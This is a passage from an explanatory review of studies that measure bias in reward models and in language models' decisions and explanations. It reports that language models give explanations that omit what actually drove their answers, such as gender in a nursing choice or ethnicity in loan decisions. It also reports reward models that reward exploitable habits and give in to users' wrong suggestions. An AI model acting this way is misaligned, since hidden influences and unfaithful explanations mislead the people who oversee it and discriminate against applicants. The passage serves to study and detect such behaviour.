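The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. People mostly shared the preference for lists, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than half. A large effect therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, so an analyst needs a standard for how the model ought to respond.

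The 60.1 per cent figure for wordiness fits Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length matters less than many researchers thought. But with 100 questions, a single model's percentage could easily be off by nearly ten points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent because the retraining discouraged a preference that people shared.

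*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for such features automatically. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six habits that a language model could exploit to get high scores. Retraining against the habits it found improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

### Influences that models leave out of their explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and averages over edited texts can check those explanations. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time over 100 runs. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

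To measure a concept's effect on a question, Matton and colleagues compare the model's distribution of answers before and after an edit:

effect = average over new values of Σₐ P(a | edited text) · ln[ P(a | edited text) / P(a | original text) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so opposite effects can't cancel as they do in the average effect. Putting the nursing percentages directly into the formula gives about 0.42. Matton and colleagues then calculate how often the explanations cite each concept, and correlate the two measures across concepts. A correlation of 1 would mean the model cites concepts in line with their influence.

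The experiment used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty was so large that the models' order could be due to chance.

The individual questions are more informative. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it couldn't tell, and explained this by citing the tasks the men were doing. The tasks had an effect of 0.03, while the men's wealth, which it never cited, had an effect of 0.64. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues think its safety training made it cautious when a question mentioned social status. The large effect shows that the explanation was incomplete, but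 it therefore doesn't show prejudice against the poor.

On 30 medical exam questions, the correlations were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

### Searching for unmentioned biases

Matton and colleagues test concepts that appear in each question. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search more widely for attributes that affect decisions but that models rarely give as a reason. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The method works as follows:

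1. An LLM reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might matter.
2. A second LLM writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it.
3. A third LLM discards attributes whose edits change too much else. This removed 42 per cent of them.
4. The model under study decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
5. A statistical test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, with a stricter threshold when there are more attributes to test.
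6. The method reports an attribute only if the model cites it as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

Because both versions are rewrites, changes that the rewriter makes to every text should cancel out, much as they do in RATE. These are four of the results:

| Decision | Model | Change | Average effect | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | man to woman | +4.3 points | 10.9% |
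| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | majority to minority ethnicity | +6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | majority to minority religion | +3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Spanish added | +4.0 points | 11.8% |

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude refused the applicant described as Caucasian and, in its reasoning, called the income suspicious for a janitor. It approved the otherwise identical African American applicant and described the same income as strong.

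Across all three tasks, every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues say their hiring effects should be read as lower bounds because their strict test leaves out borderline results. The test probably did miss some biases, but that doesn't make the reported effects too small. When a study can barely detect effects of this size, the ones that pass the test tend to be overestimates.

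The average also does not show how many decisions changed. For religion, the reported p-value implies that about 14 per cent of the 2,500 pairs got different decisions, roughly 9 per cent in favour of the minority religion and 5 per cent against it. The model ran only once on each version, so some of these differences must be random, and the 14 per cent is not the share of applicants for whom religion mattered.

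To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain attributes. The method found 85 per cent of the biases the model had been told to hide, and correctly left out all those the model had been told to state openly.

A model may have no reported bias only because its reasoning mentions the attributes that influence its decisions. This is largely why the method reported none for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, where the model's reasoning mentioned most of the demographic attributes. Someone checking for discrimination should therefore also look at the effects that the method filters out.

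### How the choice of attributes and texts limits the result

Even a simple attribute can have several definitions. Arcuschin and colleagues' method signalled gender by changing pronouns, changing first names or adding phrases such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, some versions gave effects of between 2.8 and 5.1 points, and the method excluded others because Claude's stated reasons included gender. The 52 biases the study reports include many near-duplicates of this kind.

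An edit can also change more than its label suggests. In the Spanish example, the rewriter added fluency in the language and also experience translating documents, which an employer might reasonably value.

Attributes that nobody proposes go untested. The LLM that suggested the attributes had only the applications, not the model's decisions, so it could easily have missed an influence that people wouldn't expect. The quality check also favours attributes that are easy to edit over ones like how well an applicant argues, which is much harder to change without changing what the applicant says.

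The texts matter just as much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give in to users who suggest a wrong answer. The edit is exact, because it only adds a sentence with the user's opinion. The table shows how often three reward models that had preferred the right answer gave in, on four sets of questions:

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
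| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Skywork-Llama-8B gave in twice as often as Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K-MC, a set of school mathematics problems, but little more than half as often on PlausibleQA. A developer choosing between them would need to test both on questions like those the reward model will score.
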